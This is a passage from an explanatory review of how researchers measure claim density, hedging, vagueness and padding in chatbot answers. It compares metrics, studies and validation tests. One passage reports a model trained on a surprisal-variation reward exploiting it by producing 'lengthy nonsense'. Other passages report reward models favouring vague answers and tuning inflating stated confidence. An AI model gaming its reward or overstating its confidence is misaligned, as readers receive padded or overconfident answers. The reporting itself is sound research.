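If only the fullest version of each claim is kept, a detailed claim counts no more than a vague one. Song and colleagues treat "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." as a single claim. Deleting the date and place would shorten the sentence and raise its density, although the reader would learn less. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) address this in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* by weighting each distinct claim according to how far it narrows down the possibilities.

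### Instructions, explanations and arguments

Most programs for extracting claims come from fact-checking, so they are designed to extract statements that evidence could prove true or false. Much of what people ask chatbots for doesn't take that form. VeriScore excludes advice by design, which would include "Boil it for 10 minutes", so all four egg answers could have a density of zero. Metropolitansky and Larson note that a bullet point such as "Investing in renewable energy sources" might be either advice or a report of what a company did, and that a program may not have enough of the surrounding text to distinguish them. To measure density in instructions, a developer would have to change the prompt so that each instruction counts as a claim.

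The number of checkable claims also varies with the type of writing. In GPT-4's answers, Song and colleagues found an average of 2.31 per sentence in continuations of non-fiction books, 1.71 in simple explanations for lay readers, and 0.03 in stories. A story with almost no checkable claims isn't necessarily padded. An analogy, such as the comparison of a plant pigment to "a superhero cape" in one of their examples, may be what makes an explanation clear, but its words lower the number of claims per word if the extractor ignores it.

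Opinions cause a similar problem. *TriQua* (2026), a fact-checking method, tells a model to reduce "The innovative Company X released Product Y" to "Company X released Product Y". Treating "innovative" as an extra word seems right if the user asked when the product came out, but if the user asked which companies are innovative, the same rule would remove the answer and leave only background.

Splitting can also remove the qualifications that make a claim accurate. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that FActScore-style splitting often weakens wording about how certain a claim is or who made it. The lost qualifications then look like padding, as they do in a deletion test.

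Arguments are harder still, because their content lies partly in how the claims connect. Song and colleagues cite a sentence saying that the impeachment of US president Andrew Johnson set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreements. Splitting that sentence into short facts would lose its point. Min and colleagues limit FActScore to facts that are not open to debate.

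Splitting even a simple explanation into separate facts can lose the connection between them. "Eggs take longer to boil at high altitude because water boils at a lower temperature there" contains two facts and the information that one explains the other. A program that extracts only the two facts would give a higher density to a shorter answer that listed them without the "because". TREC's approach handles this better, since an assessor who starts from the question can make the reason a separate vital nugget.

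## Telling empty hedges from informative ones

A hedge is wording that weakens or qualifies a claim. A hedge such as "probably" may be the reader's only sign that the claim could be wrong, but measures of density penalize it because it makes an answer longer without adding a claim.

| Kind of hedge | Example | When it helps the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of confidence | "It probably takes 10 minutes." | The model is less reliable on this claim than on others |
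| Condition that limits a claim | "Boil it for longer at high altitude." | The condition applies to some readers |
| Blanket disclaimer | "I'm an AI and can make mistakes." | The reader doesn't already know this |
| Vague wording | "Boiling an egg can depend on many factors." | The model can't be more specific without risking an error |

### Finding hedges in an answer

The simplest method is to search for words on a list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a short list that includes "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "probably", "unclear" and any word beginning with "seem" or "appear". The program matches whole words, so "maybe" doesn't also count as "may". It ignores a match if any of the three tokens before it is a word such as "not" or "never". This rule stops "not clearly" from counting as a sign of certainty, but it would also discard "not likely",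 which is still a hedge.

Ten of the 39 words in the padded egg answer P are vague hedging, but the list catches none of them. It would also count the "may" in "You may add salt" as a hedge, although that "may" gives permission. A trained classifier can use the surrounding words to avoid such mistakes, but someone has to label examples to train it.

A language model can extract hedges with only a prompt. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's hedge extraction against 300 samples they had labelled by hand. The model missed none of the hedges, and 97% of those it extracted were correct. The task was easier than usual because they had told the models that wrote the text to use at most one hedge per sentence.

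Hedges also vary in strength. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) includes a lexicon that gives each phrase a range of confidence levels instead of a single number. A group of language models estimated the ranges.

Even a perfect count of hedges would not measure padding. To decide whether a hedge is padding, an evaluator must judge whether it should change what the reader believes or does.

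### Does the hedge change what the reader should believe or do?

It is often easy to tell whether a condition, such as the warning about altitude, is informative. Statements of confidence are harder to judge, because "probably" may be informative from one model and empty from another. An evaluator has to check many answers to see which are wrong.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 25 wrong. It hedges 20 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones.

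| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| Unhedged answers | 5 | 65 | 7% |
| All answers | 25 | 75 | 25% |

These hedges are informative, because a reader who checked only the 30 hedged answers would find 20 of the 25 errors. If the model had placed the same number of hedges at random, about 25% of both the hedged and unhedged answers would be wrong, and the reader would find only seven or eight errors.

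If the model hedged all 100 answers, the reader could not use the hedges to decide which answers to check. Blanket disclaimers have the same weakness, although a first-time user may learn from one that the model makes mistakes.

Telling a model to hedge everything can also reduce the content of its answers. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues told a Llama model and a Qwen model to avoid definitive claims and use words such as "may" and "might". The instruction didn't limit length or depth, but comprehensiveness scores fell by about 26% for both models.

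Deleting hedges increases density whether or not they are informative. Suppose each of the 100 answers makes one claim in 10 words, and a hedge adds one word. The answers then contain 75 true claims in 1,030 words, a density of 0.073. Deleting the 30 hedges raises the density to 0.075. But 25% of the unhedged answers are now wrong, compared with 7% before, so the model sounds overconfident even though its claims are as accurate as before. A developer can detect this by reporting density together with the share of unhedged claims that are wrong.

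### Do models hedge when they are likely to be wrong?

*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) applies a similar calculation to real models. It defines the confidence of a phrase such as "probably" as the accuracy of the answers that contain it. This accuracy varied considerably between sets of questions, rising and falling with the model's overall accuracy. A reader who learns what "probably" means on easy questions therefore can't assume it means the same on hard ones.

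Liu and Cohan compared hedges with a model's consistency instead of its accuracy. They asked each of 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same questions several times. Their confidence score for a sentence was the share of that model's other answers that didn't contradict it. A model can repeat the same mistake every time, so a high score doesn't mean the sentence is true.

The average scores for different hedging phrases were close. Most models ranked the phrases in a fairly similar order across datasets, but largely because hedged sentences scored differently from unhedged ones. For Qwen3-32B, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. The presence of a hedge therefore seems to carry more information than the choice of phrase. If so, replacing "it seems quite possible that" with "perhaps" would save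 words and lose little information.

### Confidence after preference training

Training can also change how confident a model sounds. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared three models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. They asked each model for the probability that its chosen answer was right on three sets of multiple-choice questions. The stated probability rose in all nine comparisons, often with little or no gain in accuracy.

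Tuning the models to state higher confidence sometimes brought that confidence closer to their accuracy. On school science questions, Llama 3.1-8B was right 82.2% of the time both before and after tuning, while its average stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%. It went from 33 points too cautious to 8 points too confident. The calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell in six of the nine comparisons.

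Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the opposite. They asked six models to describe their confidence on a scale from "very low" to "very high". Every model had a higher calibration error after it was tuned into a chatbot, and the average rose from 0.34 to 0.50. A difference in method could explain the conflict. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the answer a model had chosen, which was usually right, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options, three of which were wrong. A model that expressed high confidence in everything would do reasonably well on the first test and badly on the second.

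The tuned models' confidence also depended on who appeared to have given the answer, which doesn't affect whether the answer is right. On a scale from 0 to 1, their confidence was 0.27 higher on average when the researchers presented an answer as the model's own than when they presented the same answer as the user's.

Neither study isolates preference training from the rest of the tuning process. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) comes closer by training the same model, Qwen3-4B, in three ways on the same data. It measures how often a correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one, which would be 0.5 by chance. The rate was 0.879 after training on example answers, 0.809 after reinforcement learning, and 0.785 after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) also reports worse calibration after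 tuning, but it measures token probabilities, which users don't normally see.

In these experiments, researchers either asked models for their confidence or calculated it. They did not measure the hedges that models add unprompted in ordinary answers. The results suggest that training can make confidence less reliable, but they don't show whether training makes models hedge more or less.

How much a reward model favors hedging may depend on its preference data. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a reward model's preferences had a rank correlation of 0.34 with length but only 0.07 with the number of hedge words. After further training on pairs where the preferred answer was longer and more hedged, the correlation with hedging rose to 0.26.

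Some evaluations discourage hedging. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that most mainstream tests penalise expressions of uncertainty. For example, a test that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know" rewards guessing. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that LLM judges were biased against hedged answers. Human judges showed almost no such bias, and their accuracy was 87.3% without hedges and 87.0% with weakening phrases.

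*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found disclaimers in 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 but only 0.97% in 2025. Developers may have removed padding, or patients may have lost useful warnings. The rate alone can't show which, because a disclaimer is more informative if it appears mainly when a patient needs urgent care. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* describes a way to test whether disclaimers follow urgency. Two people rated the urgency of 227 real patient questions, and the researchers classified the disclaimers and referrals in four models' answers.

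### What happens to caveats when models are brief

Requests for brevity can make models worse at correcting false assumptions. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models questions based partly on satire and misinformation. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. A good answer must reject the premise, which usually takes more words than naming a country. Instructions to answer briefly significantly affected 11 of the models and lowered resistance to misinformation by up to 20%. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that short answers leave out the explanation needed to reject a false claim, but they did not count caveats to test this.

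In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) found that large models' accuracy rose by 26 percentage points when he limited answers to 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension. But the test used only 115 of 1,485 problems, chosen because small models had done better on them than large ones. Almost any change of prompt might improve large models' results on problems chosen this way. The benchmarks also had fixed answers, so they did not test whether a model would challenge a misleading question.

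An answer only slightly shorter than another can omit important details. *Comparative analysis of the performance of the large language models* tested four models on urology questions. On general questions, o3-mini had the lowest median score, 17.5, which the paper attributes largely to terse wording that left out qualifying details. The best model, a version of o3-mini with a higher reasoning setting, scored 22.0. The higher-reasoning version's answers were about 8% shorter than DeepSeek-V3's, and o3-mini's were about 14% shorter. Across all the models, length correlated only weakly, and not significantly, with accuracy.

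An answer can also lose a caveat without losing a hedge word. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* describes three such changes, all of which make a finding sound broader:

- **Dropping a quantity:** "75% of patients improved" becomes "patients improved".
- **Changing the tense:** "the treatment reduced pain" becomes "the treatment reduces pain".
- **Adding advice:** "patients benefited from the treatment" becomes "doctors should recommend the treatment".

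None of these sentences contains a word from the hedge list described earlier, so a program using that list would report no loss. Asking models for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with simply asking for a summary.

### Separating vagueness from length

Vague wording is difficult to study because vague answers may also be long. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to separate the two by comparing vague and specific answers of similar length. They used 100 questions about language-technology research, a field where readers need specific answers. GPT-4o prepared each pair in three steps:

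1. It answered the question.
2. It rewrote the answer to mention many aspects of the topic without explaining them.
3. It rewrote the vague version to explain the most relevant aspect in depth, at roughly the same length.

The researchers compared the two rewritten versions with each other and left out the original answer, because rewriting can introduce quirks that both versions should share. The versions match in length only approximately, since the match depends on GPT-4o following the instruction.

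They then calculated two figures for each model. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model preferred the vague answer. Miscalibration is the share in which its choice differed from that of most human judges. The second figure is necessary because a model and the judges can prefer the vague answer equally often but disagree on individual pairs. If each preferred it in half the pairs, but never in the same ones, miscalibration would be 100%.

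Four reward models scored the vague answer higher about 61% of the time on average, and their choices differed from the human majority's in more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as judges, also chose vague answers more often than people did. In a separate test of length, the reward models scored an artificially lengthened answer higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time.

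Three of the researchers made the human judgements of vagueness, because the questions required expertise. Their reported agreement was 85.7%, but this figure counts a two-to-one vote as two-thirds agreement. They were unanimous on only about 57% of the pairs included in the calculation.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that annotators may penalise vague statements less because they are harder to disprove. To correct the reward models' bias toward vague answers, they trained the models on 1,000 extra pairs in which the rejected answer was deliberately vague. The preference for vague answers fell by about 30 percentage points, and disagreement with the human judges fell by about 23. For length, the same approach reduced disagreement by only 3.4 points, well within the margin of error.

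Claim density can also be higher for a vague answer than for a specific one. The paper gives two answers to a question about the benefits of exercise. The vague one, "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being," makes four claims in 12 words, a density of 0.33. The specific one begins "Regular exercise reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk", which makes three claims in 10 words, a density of 0.30.

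### Weighing claims by how much they narrow the possibilities

Goren and colleagues address this problem with a measure of the information in each claim. For a claim about a person, they compare the number of people it could describe with the number of people in Wikidata, a public database. The formula is

information = 1 − log(number of people who fit the claim) / log(number of people).

Wikidata listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. The claim that someone was born in London therefore scores 0.39, and the claim that they were born in England scores 0.28. The claim that someone is a person scores 0, and a claim that fits only one person scores 1.

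A density measure can use these scores instead of the number of claims. "Alan Turing was born in London" and "Alan Turing was born in England" both make one claim in six words, so their ordinary density is the same. When claims are weighted by information, the first sentence has a density of 0.065 and the second 0.047.

The researchers use the measure to study deliberate vagueness. Their method, selective abstraction, makes a claim less specific when the model isn't confident in it:

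1. The model writes an answer and splits it into claims.
2. It states its confidence in each claim.
3. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions and states its confidence in each.
4. It keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if there isn't one.
5. It combines the remaining claims into a new answer.

A model that is unsure of Amelia Earhart's exact date of birth might still be confident about the year. Giving only the year would be more useful than leaving out her birth. Vagueness can also save words. In 2023, Google's Bard chatbot wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside our solar system. Saying only that the telescope had taken pictures of such planets would have been shorter and true.

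Goren and colleagues tested five models on requests for biographies and on questions about other subjects. They varied the confidence threshold and plotted the share of false claims against the share of the original information that remained. A smaller area under this curve means fewer errors for the same amount of information. Compared with deleting uncertain claims, selective abstraction reduced the area by an average of 21% for biographies and 13% for other subjects. The largest reduction, 36%, was for GPT-5.2's biographies.

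The method depends on the model's stated confidence, so it can't fix errors for which that confidence is high. In the researchers' tests, stated confidence still worked better than measures based on token probabilities. Human and LLM judges generally preferred the new answers to the originals, though the strength of the preference varied between models.

The information measure relies on Wikidata, which is incomplete, and its formula treats everyone in Wikidata as equally likely to be the subject of a claim. The measure is also hard to apply to advice such as "Boil it for 10 minutes", because there is no obvious set of people or things to count. The score doesn't depend on the user's question, so an obscure but irrelevant fact can score highly.

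A less specific claim must still answer the question. In Zhang and colleagues' example of a dataset with 3,029 entries, "about 3,000" would satisfy many readers, but "it is very large" would not. It would be more useful for the model to say it doesn't know the size.

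## Cheap density scores and the tests they must pass

Counting the claims in an answer, or measuring how much information they contain, usually takes several calls to a language model. Some researchers use scores that take less compute and need only a word count, a program that labels parts of speech, or the probabilities from a small language model. They can score thousands of answers quickly this way, but none of these scores measures what a sentence means.

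### Surprisal and its variation

The surprisal of a token is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that a language model assigned to the token before seeing it. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/16 has a surprisal of 4 bits. Predictable words carry little information, so stock phrases such as "Great question!" should lower a text's mean surprisal.

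Suppose a model gives these probabilities to the words of the thinned egg answer T:

| Word | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Boil | 1/16 | 4 |
| it | 1/2 | 1 |
| for | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/8 | 3 |
| minutes | 1/2 | 1 |

The mean surprisal is 2 bits and the standard deviation is 1.26 bits. The coefficient of variation, 1.26 / 2 = 0.63, measures how unevenly surprisal is spread over the whole text. A local measure uses the surprisals of each run of three words to calculate |first + third − 2 × second|, which is zero if surprisal rises or falls steadily. The three runs in T give 3, 2 and 4, which average 3.

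Researchers disagree about whether a higher score means denser text. In *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, Li and Xu (2026) use "information density" as another name for mean surprisal, so a higher mean signals denser text. Shaib and colleagues calculated mean token entropy with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and treat a higher mean as a sign of less dense text. Entropy is the average surprisal over all the tokens that could come next, so it is high when many continuations are plausible. They don't explain their choice, though it could be justified if vague writing leaves more continuations open. Elsewhere in the paper, they call the same measure surprisal.

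Shaib and colleagues also disagree with Li and Xu about how information density should vary within a text. According to the theory of uniform information density, people prefer language that spreads information evenly because it is easier to process, so Shaib and colleagues treat uneven density as a sign of slop. Li and Xu expect the density of good text to change gradually from word to word but vary widely over the full length, as when a dense technical talk opens with greetings.

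The theory also suggests that the densest wording isn't always the best. In "My boss confirmed that we were absolutely crazy", a deletion test would remove "that" because the sentence means the same without it. But "that" may help readers by delaying a less predictable word.

### Training a model on uniformity

Li and Xu turned these ideas into a training method. They trained two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with a reward for high variation over the whole answer and low variation between neighbouring tokens. The trained Llama model's answers averaged 1,799 tokens in one evaluation and 1,825 in another, which is 2% to 3% shorter than the 1,861-token average for the same model trained with SimPO, an existing method. The two methods had similar win rates.

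This small drop in length isn't evidence of higher density. Li and Xu don't report mean surprisal, or any other density score, for the trained models' answers.

Another experiment by Li and Xu shows how a model can exploit a surprisal score. They trained Mistral-7B with variation in surprisal over the whole answer as the only reward. Its answers averaged 1,500 tokens before training, 812 after training that rewarded more variation, and 7,221 after training that rewarded less. Li and Xu suggest that "lengthy nonsense" is an effective way to reduce variation. Llama's answers changed much less in length, but both models did worse than before training in length-controlled comparisons.

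The researchers also examined how the trained Llama model used "that" in 4,817 clauses from telephone conversations. Compared with SimPO, the new training made the model favour the word more often where it smoothed the flow of information. But the model still favoured including "that" in 91% of the cases where the word was redundant by the researchers' formula. They conclude that it is easier to teach a model to include a useful word than to omit a needless one.

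### Counting kinds of words

Propositional idea density, which Shaib and colleagues also used, uses a text's grammar to estimate how many ideas it expresses. A program counts verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions, adjusts the count for certain common sequences, and divides by the number of words. A higher score is meant to indicate more information.

A second score divides content words by function words, and a higher ratio is again meant to signal density. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026), a September study of more than 84,000 conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini, counted nouns, verbs and adjectives as content words and everything else as function words.

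Here are both scores for the complete answer D and the padded answer P, without the adjustments for common sequences:

| Answer | Ideas per word | Content words per function word |
|---|---|---|
| D | 7/13 = 0.54 | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| P | 23/39 = 0.59 | 19/20 = 0.95 |

Both scores wrongly rate P as denser than D, because P's recap and its remark about "many factors" are full of verbs and nouns. The second score also counts the numbers 10 and 5, which the cook needs most, as function words. The first score depends on how the program labels a few words. If it labels "boiling" and "cooling" in P's recap as nouns instead of verbs, P's idea density falls to 0.54, the same as D's.

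Wang and colleagues call their ratio only a proxy for information density. They compared it with two signs of user difficulty: repeating an earlier request and calling the model's answer confusing. On its own, the ratio had no significant association with either.

In conversations about finance, the association depended on length. Users were less likely to say that longer answers confused them when the ratio was low, and more likely to when it was high. The two trends crossed at about 150 to 200 words, but the researchers warn against treating this range as a general threshold. They found no such pattern in conversations about health.

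### Adding a measure of novelty

Counting word types can't detect repetition, so Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026), in *MT-PINGEVAL*, added a term for novelty. In their benchmark, two models hold a conversation to solve a puzzle, and each has information that the other lacks. The score for a conversation is

lexical density = 100 × share of content words × novelty.

The researchers measure novelty with TF-IDF, a standard formula that gives a word more weight if it is frequent in one passage but rare in the others. They average these weights within each turn of the conversation and then across turns. If 60% of the words are content words and novelty is 0.5, the score is 30.

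High density scores did not correlate with success at the puzzles. In one, the models had to work out which of two chess positions came earlier in a game. Gemma3-12B had the highest lexical density, with phrases such as "strong central pawn structure", but its accuracy was about chance level.

Eisenstein and colleagues also compared the models with people who had done a similar task, in which one partner describes a picture and the other finds it in a set. The human conversations had an average density of 24.95, while the models' averages ranged from 40 to 70. Yet the people succeeded 86% to 91% of the time, more often than the models. Unlike the models, they spoke aloud, had no word limit and chose from more pictures. Speech explains much of the difference in density. Words such as "okay" and "um" lower the score, and they appeared in 89% of the human conversations. But a listener can say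 "okay" to show that a description was clear.

### Matching a reference answer

The last of these scores needs a reference answer. Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, gave models scrambled four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The models had to restore the order and explain the meaning in one line. The researchers scored the density of each explanation as

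density = ROUGE precision × brevity penalty.

ROUGE precision is the share of an explanation that matches the reference. The brevity penalty here lowers the score of an explanation that is longer than the reference without adding enough meaning, whereas in machine translation it usually lowers the score of a text that is too short.

Kang and colleagues don't give a formula for the penalty, so suppose it equals the reference length divided by the answer length whenever the answer is longer. For the egg answers, with D as the reference, P scores 13/39 × 13/39 = 0.11 and D scores 1. But T also scores 1, because all five of its words match and it is too short to be penalized. This score penalizes P's padding but not T's missing instructions.

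### A density score that measured only length

The capped keyword count mentioned earlier shows how a density score can become a measure of length. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, published in August 2026, asked five models 68 questions about ethics, culture, health and social life. It posed each question in English and Norwegian and requested answers in both languages. Removing questions that a model had refused left 1,348 answers.

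A program then picked out keywords of one or two words each, and the researchers divided the number of keywords by the number of words in the answer. The program stopped at 30 keywords, and nearly all answers except the shortest came close to that limit. A 200-word answer with 30 keywords scores 15 per 100 words, and a 400-word answer with 30 keywords scores 7.5, regardless of their content.

| Language of prompt | Language of answer | Average words | Average keywords per 100 words |
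|---|---|---|---|
| English | Norwegian | 203.8 | 20.16 |
| Norwegian | English | 268.2 | 14.30 |
| Norwegian | Norwegian | 344.6 | 12.60 |
| English | English | 427.8 | 9.67 |

The rank correlation between density and length was about −1.0, so sorting the answers by density was almost the same as sorting them from shortest to longest. The researchers recognised this and describe the score as a companion to the word count, not as separate evidence that the shorter answers were more efficient. Even so, the paper's highlights credit the shorter answers with "greater lexical efficiency", and someone who read only the highlights could mistake the density result for an independent finding.

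Cut-off answers made the problem worse. The researchers found 110 answers that ended without final punctuation, 58 of them Norwegian answers to Norwegian prompts. Most of the models had a limit of 1,000 tokens per answer, which Norwegian text uses up faster than English. If an answer already has 30 keywords when it hits the limit, losing the remaining words raises its density.

Raising the cap would help but wouldn't remove the effect of length. Longer texts reuse more of their vocabulary, so the number of different keywords per word would still tend to fall. The gzip ratio also depends on length, for a similar reason.

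### Altering the text

A developer can find many of these faults by altering an answer in a known way and checking whether the score responds correctly. Four alterations need no human judgement beyond choosing a good answer to start from:

- **Double the text.** The reader gets the same information from twice as many words, so density should halve.
- **Insert filler.** Density should fall.
- **Shuffle the words.** The text no longer makes sense, so density should fall to almost nothing.
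- **Cut off the end.** If the original had no padding, the score should not improve.

The table shows how each score responds, with failures in bold. The entries follow from the definitions of the scores, not from experiments.

| Score | Doubled | Filler inserted | Shuffled | End cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean surprisal, if higher means denser | Falls | Falls for stock phrases, **can rise for unusual ones** | **Rises** | **Can rise** |
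| Idea density | **No change** | **Can rise** | **Little change** | **Can rise** |
| Content words per function word | **No change** | **Can rise** | **Little change** | **Can rise** |
| Lexical density with novelty | **Can stay the same** | Falls for words like "um", **can rise for others** | **No change within a turn** | **Can rise** |
| ROUGE precision with penalty | Falls | Falls | **No change if ROUGE ignores word order** | **Can stay perfect** |
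| Capped keywords per word | Halves | Falls | **Little change** | **Rises** |

Mean surprisal handles doubling well because a language model can predict the second copy from the first. If each word in the second copy of T had a surprisal of 0.2 bits, the mean would fall from 2 bits to 1.1. But "minutes it 10 boil for" is much harder to predict than the original, so shuffled text looks dense. Reversing the score, as Shaib and colleagues do with entropy, would probably pass the shuffling test but make repetitive text look dense.

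Doubling a text doesn't change its content-word ratio because it doubles both content words and function words. The novelty term in lexical density may not penalize the repetition either. In its simplest form, TF-IDF weights a word by log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of turns and *n* is the number that contain the word. Repeating a whole conversation doubles both numbers, so the weight stays the same. Eisenstein and colleagues also note that conversations with fewer turns can score higher for reasons unrelated to how informative they are.

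Claim density can also fail the cut-off test if the missing part was less dense than the rest, so all of these scores need a measure of coverage alongside them.

To test their score, Kang and colleagues prepared six versions of the output for each of 400 items. The table shows the average scores for four of the versions. The last column is a separate score for whether the explanation is logically compatible with the reference.

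| Version | Density | Logical validity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and concise | 0.748 | 0.887 |
| Correct but verbose | 0.493 | 0.872 |
| Too literal | 0.605 | 0.318 |
| Contradicts the reference | 0.561 | 0.185 |

The density score fell when the researchers added words, as it should. But it ranked the concise, contradictory explanations above the correct, verbose ones, so a developer who chose answers by density alone would prefer the wrong ones. The two scores work better together because the validity score detects those errors.

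### Controlling for length

The capped keyword score passes the doubling and filler tests, but so would a score that gave fewer points to longer answers. Detecting a score that only penalizes length requires comparing answers of equal length.

Suppose a developer adds one of two eight-word sentences to D, bringing it to 21 words either way. "Boiling an egg can depend on many factors" is filler, while "Boil it for longer at very high altitude" is useful to a cook in the mountains.

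| Score | D with filler | D with useful sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | 21 | 21 |
| Relevant claims per word | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Ideas per word | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Content words per function word | 0.91 | 0.75 |

Idea density scores the useful sentence above the filler in this pair, although it scored P above D. The content-word ratio is higher for the filler. One pair is weak evidence, so a proper test would use many pairs on different subjects, with people confirming which sentence in each pair is useful.

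The other check is whether the score adds anything to a plain word count. A rank correlation between score and length near −1 or 1 is a warning, but it isn't always a fault, because long answers may contain more padding. The stronger test, which the ConCISE study didn't include, is whether the score predicts human ratings better than length does. If long and short answers differ in many ways, a developer can also sort answers into narrow bands of length, as Singhal and colleagues did with reward scores, and check whether the score still correlates with human ratings within each band.

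### Other languages and tokenizers

A score can also depend on how a language forms words or how a tokenizer divides them. In the August 2026 study, when the prompts were in English, Norwegian answers had 52% fewer words and 54% fewer characters than English ones, but only 25% fewer tokens. Norwegian joins words that English keeps apart, so "information density" becomes "informasjonstetthet", and the tokenizer splits Norwegian words into more pieces.

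Measuring density per word instead of per token can reverse a comparison. Norwegian answers to Norwegian prompts averaged 344.6 words and 804.3 tokens, while English answers to English prompts averaged 427.8 words and 614.1 tokens. If both sets contained the same number of claims, the Norwegian answers would be about 24% denser per word but about 24% less dense per token.

Mean surprisal has the same problem. If a word has a total surprisal of 6 bits, a tokenizer that keeps it whole gives a mean of 6 bits per token, and one that splits it into three pieces gives a mean of 2. Dividing total surprisal by the number of characters avoids this within a language. Comparisons between languages remain difficult because a model trained mostly on English will predict Norwegian less accurately. A simple check is to translate a set of answers faithfully and see whether their scores rank them in the same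 order.

### Agreement with human readers

Kang and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,000 explanations for how concise and informative it was. The rank correlation between their density score and the average rating was 0.743 in Simplified Chinese, 0.717 in Traditional Chinese, 0.685 in Korean and 0.665 in Japanese. They advise using the scores only for relative comparisons, especially in languages where agreement is weaker. They don't report how well an explanation's length would have predicted the ratings. Length might have predicted them well, because raters were instructed to mark down redundancy.

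These were one-line explanations with reference meanings for comparison, and agreement may be lower for ordinary answers. When Shaib and colleagues tried to predict the editors' judgments of slop, the set of measures that included surprisal did worse than grammatical features, whose best result was 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That test covered slop in general, not padding specifically. To validate a padding score, a developer would do better to ask several readers which parts of an answer are unnecessary, and to measure how often the readers agree with one another before comparing their judgments with the score.

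## Checking whether a shortened answer is denser, thinner or cut off

A developer who has made a chatbot briefer needs to know what was in the missing words. Scoring the new answers alone can't show this, so the developer has to compare old and new answers to the same questions. This paired test has five steps:

1. Choose the questions and collect the original model's answers.
2. Write a list of claims for each question before seeing any shortened answers.
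3. Collect the shortened answers, changing nothing except the length control.
4. For each question, calculate length retention (the new length divided by the old) and coverage of the listed claims.
5. Check whether each new answer finishes its last sentence, list or code block.

Writing the list in advance stops an evaluator from deciding afterwards that a missing claim was unimportant.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues combine the two figures from step 4 into one number:

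length-coverage gap = length retention − coverage.

In the table, the padded egg answer P counts as the original and the other three answers count as attempts to shorten it. The list contains the three required claims.

| Shortened answer | Length retention | Coverage | Gap | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (complete, no padding) | 13/39 | 3/3 | −0.67 | Finished |
| T (thinned) | 5/39 | 1/3 | −0.21 | Finished |
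| C (cut off) | 13/39 | 0/3 | +0.33 | Unfinished |

A negative gap means that the answer lost a smaller share of its content than of its words. D has the lowest gap, but T's is also negative, even though T leaves out the cooling instructions. P has so much padding that even a careless cut can raise the number of claims per word. The gap is also zero for both an unchanged answer and an empty one. Reports of the gap therefore have to include coverage.

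Averages can also hide failures. If half of a model's new answers resembled D and half resembled C, average coverage would be 50% and the average gap −0.17, which looks like a modest success. Separate counts of the answers that were cut off, those that finished but lost required claims, and those that kept them all are more informative.

The result depends on where the listed claims come from. P makes a fourth distinct claim, that boiling an egg can depend on many factors. If the list held all four of P's claims, D's coverage would fall to 75%, although the cook would lose nothing useful. A list taken from the old answer is easier to produce because a language model can extract it automatically. But padding then counts as content, and the new answer gets no credit for a required claim that the old one lacked.

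### Stopping a model early

Experiments with a method called MinimalLM show why the check for unfinished endings matters. Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026), in *Say Less, Mean Better*, published in November, designed the method to shorten answers without retraining the model. A language model ends an answer by writing a special stop token. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, and in this study it always wrote the token with the highest one. MinimalLM adds a boost to the stop token's score:

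boost = 1.1 × *g* × *ℓ* × *m*.

Here *g* rises from 0 to 1 as the model becomes less certain of the next token, *ℓ* rises from 0 to 1 as the answer gets longer, and *m* is the difference between the highest score and the stop token's score. The stop token gets the highest score when the boost exceeds *m*, which happens when 1.1 × *g* × *ℓ* exceeds 1. This condition doesn't depend on whether the model has answered the question. With the researchers' settings, the boost has no effect until an answer reaches about 380 tokens.

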